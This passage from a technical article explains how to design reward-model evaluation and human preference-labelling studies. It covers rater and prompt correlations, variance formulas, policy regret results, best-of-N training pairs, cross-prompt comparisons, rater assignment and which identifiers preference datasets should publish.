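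However, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer ratings on more items. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. In the simulations in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), measures that compare the whole distribution of answers often worked best with 40 to 100 labels per item. For accuracy against the most common answer, the best number was 40 on one dataset and 1 on another. A developer who wants to know how divided people are about each pair therefore needs many labels per pair, but new prompts are usually a better use of the budget when the goal is agreement with individual raters' choices.

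### The floor set by the number of raters

With P prompts, R raters and n comparisons, and no rater judging a prompt twice, the variance of the accuracy is

σ² × [ρ_P / P + ρ_R / R + (1 − ρ_P − ρ_R) / n],

where ρ_P and ρ_R are the correlations within prompts and within raters. However many comparisons the same people make, the middle term stays the same. In the earlier test set of 8,000 comparisons, with correlations of 0.2 and 0.02, that term makes up 77% of the variance.

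| Test set | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8,000 comparisons, 1,000 prompts, 20 raters | ±3.2 points |
| 16,000 comparisons, 2,000 prompts, 20 raters | ±3.0 points |
| 8,000 comparisons, 1,000 prompts, 40 raters | ±2.5 points |
| 8,000 comparisons, 1,000 prompts, 100 raters | ±2.0 points |

Psychologists describe the same limit in terms of power, the chance that a study detects a real difference. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that if the number of stimuli is fixed, adding participants generally raises power only to a maximum below 100%. In one of their examples, two groups of faces differ by half a standard deviation. With eight faces in total and 30% of the variance due to differences between faces, the maximum under their formula is about 20%. With 32 faces and 10% of the variance due to those differences, it is about 99%.

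The number of raters limits power in the same way. If the two reward models in the earlier example really differ by two points, a developer with 20 raters would have only about a 48% chance of detecting the gap, even with unlimited prompts. That limit would rise to about 79% with 40 raters and about 98% with 80.

### Does a more precise accuracy predict a better policy?

The allocation rule gives a precise estimate of accuracy, but accuracy may still be a poor guide to the result of training a policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how good a guide it is in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They built ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct by flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold standard, in place of human preferences, and the other nine as imperfect substitutes for it, which gave 90 pairs.

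They then optimised a policy against each reward model in two ways. In best-of-n, the policy writes 1,280 responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other method was PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the substitute achieved:

(gold score after optimising against the substitute − initial gold score) / (gold score after optimising against the gold standard − initial gold score).

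They call any shortfall from 1 policy regret. The table gives the rank correlation between this ratio and the substitute's accuracy on different test sets.

| Test set | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench responses | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Five responses per prompt, all pairs | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Two responses per prompt, from the model being optimised | 0.644 | 0.648 |

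Going from two responses to five raised the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.03, but it cut the spread in the correlation across 64 random test sets by more than half. Taking responses from the model being optimised, instead of using the original RewardBench responses, raised the correlation for PPO but lowered it for best-of-n.

Five responses to a prompt form ten pairs, whereas two form only one, so Wen and colleagues also compared test sets with the same total number of responses. More responses per prompt generally did better than more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. The comparison ignores the cost of labels, which is why this result seems to contradict the allocation rule. With 5,000 responses, a developer can have 2,500 prompts with one pair each, or 1,000 prompts with ten pairs each. If ρ is 0.2, the 10,000 pairs in the second test set are as informative as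 about 3,600 independent ones, so the second test set is more precise than the first.

Their third comparison counted every pairwise judgment towards the budget. A simulated rater with Bradley–Terry noise made these judgments to sort the responses to each prompt. Adding responses still helped for best-of-n, but with a limited budget the benefit shrank quickly as their number grew. For PPO, additional responses gave no significant advantage. Sorting five responses can take seven judgments, which could instead label seven new pairs on seven new prompts, so using new prompts gives more precision here.

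The remaining benefit for best-of-n probably comes from a test that more closely matches the reward model's job of picking the best of many responses to one prompt. A developer can run such a test with little more labelling than the allocation rule suggests, because a knockout tournament among five responses takes only four comparisons.

These correlations are also less certain than they would be with 90 independent pairs, because the pairs come from only ten reward models, and each model appears in 18 of them. Two models agree with each other equally often whichever one serves as the gold standard, so there are only 45 distinct accuracies. A correlation of 0.65 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.75 if the 90 pairs were independent, but 0.03 to 0.91 if they were only as informative as ten independent observations. The difference between two and five responses is less uncertain,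 because both test sets use the same models. But the spread over 64 test sets doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of reward models, and flipped labels are only one way for a reward model to go wrong. When Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead, accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well than when they varied the underlying language model.

### How many candidates for each training pair?

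To build training data, developers often generate N responses to a prompt and pair the best with one of the others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that a larger N widens the score gaps that the reward model learns, which makes it easier to order two responses correctly. A larger N also concentrates the comparisons on the best responses, so the data contains less information about the middle of the range. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating responses is the main constraint.

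In one experiment with *UltraFeedback* prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 responses per prompt gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required generating twice as many responses in total. If raters compare two responses at a time, finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, so the 2,048 pairs would require 30,720 judgments, compared with 8,192 for N = 2. A large N therefore makes sense only if raters can pick out the best response at a glance, as they might with images, or if an AI model picks it.

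### Comparing responses to different prompts

Raters could also compare a response to one prompt with a response to another. Sun and colleagues argue that this would produce more accurate labels. Raters make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality, and responses to different prompts differ more on average because average quality varies from prompt to prompt. In their model, a rater who gets 67.5% of same-prompt comparisons right would get 72.5% of cross-prompt comparisons right if quality varied as much between prompts as within them.

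A test of this idea used simulated raters, whose choices came from an existing reward model's scores plus noise. With 40,000 comparisons, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The gain was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and there was little or none when they were the best and worst of ten. Randomly chosen responses had score gaps much like those of the similar pairs, which suggests that ordinary datasets could benefit from cross-prompt comparisons.

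The main weakness of this evidence is that the simulated rater has a score for every response to every prompt, so it can pick a winner even between responses to different prompts. A person may have no sensible way to choose between a correct answer about tax and a mediocre poem. The simulated rater's scores may not be comparable across prompts either, because training on same-prompt comparisons doesn't fix their overall level for each prompt.

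*Poolwise* provides evidence that such scores are partly comparable across prompts. When six open reward models each selected the top-scoring 30% of responses from 378 HelpSteer prompts, the selected responses had average human helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score before selection kept the order of responses within every prompt but lowered the selected responses' average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The prompt averages therefore contained information about quality.

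However, a reward model that ranks responses well within each prompt may still give scores that aren't comparable across prompts. In another *Poolwise* experiment, a model trained only on rating differences within prompts ordered 76.1% of same-prompt pairs correctly, against 75.3% for one that also learned each prompt's average rating. Yet the second model selected responses rated 0.12 points higher. This matters to a developer who filters a dataset by score, but not to one who only picks the best response to each prompt. *Poolwise* used ratings of single responses, and nobody has yet tested whether people can reliably compare responses across prompts. Until someone does, same-prompt comparisons are the safer use of a human labelling budget.

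### Which rater should judge which comparison?

Judd and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of judgments per rater, giving raters different stimuli (here, prompts) always yields more power than giving them all the same ones, because the study covers more stimuli. With 30 raters making 15 judgments each, the study covers 15 prompts if everyone judges the same ones (a fully crossed design) and 450 if everyone judges different ones (a fully nested design). If new prompts are expensive, splitting the raters into three blocks of ten, each with its own 15 prompts, covers 45.

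Raters should be crossed with policies, meaning that every rater judges responses from every policy during the same weeks. A rater who is generally hard to predict then lowers the accuracy for all policies alike. Without crossing, an analyst can't separate the effect of a new policy from that of new raters, which was a problem with HH-RLHF.

Limiting the number of comparisons per rater keeps a few people from dominating the data. The best limit depends on what a new rater costs. Minimising the three-part variance for a fixed budget gives

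comparisons per rater = √[(cost of a rater / cost of a comparison) × (1 − ρ_P − ρ_R) / ρ_R].

If recruiting and training a rater costs as much as 200 comparisons, the correlations used above give a limit of about 88 comparisons per rater. The 20 raters in the example made 400 each, so a developer with these costs should have hired more raters.

Assigning raters in batches can waste much of the budget. Pandita and colleagues simulated comparisons between two models using a dataset of social media comments, in which the same raters had labelled all 20 comments in a batch. When they accounted for the batches, the smallest budget that gave a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 labels to 2,500. They tried only a few budgets, and only 1,000 between those two, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. Giving each comment in a batch to a different set of raters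 would avoid much of this loss.

Some overlap is still necessary to tell difficult prompts from unusual raters. A small shared pool is enough. OpenAI set aside 10–20% of each rater's work for this in its summarisation project. If 100 raters make 80 comparisons each, and eight of each rater's comparisons come from a common pool of 80 pairs, every pair in the pool gets ten judgments. Asking some raters to judge a few of the same pairs again some weeks later would also separate stable tastes from inconsistency.

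### What a dataset should publish

This planning requires knowing how large the correlations are, and outsiders can estimate them only from data with identifiers. Few preference datasets include a full set of identifiers, and other kinds of labelled data have the same problem. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of why annotators disagree, notes that none of its datasets identifies the batches in which annotators worked, and that analysts may not be able to reconstruct them.

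| Information for each comparison | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| Prompt and response identifiers | Keep prompts together in a split and find pairs that share a response |
| Conversation identifier and turn number | Keep whole conversations on one side of a split |
| Rater pseudonym, labelling company and batch | Cluster by rater and test the reward model on new raters |
| Name and version of the policy behind each response | Test the reward model on unseen policies |
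| Every individual label, with its date and the order of the responses | Measure disagreement, drift and position bias |

Each rater's pseudonym has to stay the same across the whole dataset. Random codes are enough, although a long record of one person's choices and written prompts may still reveal who they are.

A developer who can't release identifiers for privacy reasons can still publish the number of prompts, conversations, raters and policies, along with the intra-cluster correlation for each. When reporting average cluster sizes, the developer should weight each cluster by its number of comparisons, so that prolific raters count proportionately more. A reader can then calculate the design effect from the average and the correlation, without access to the labels.
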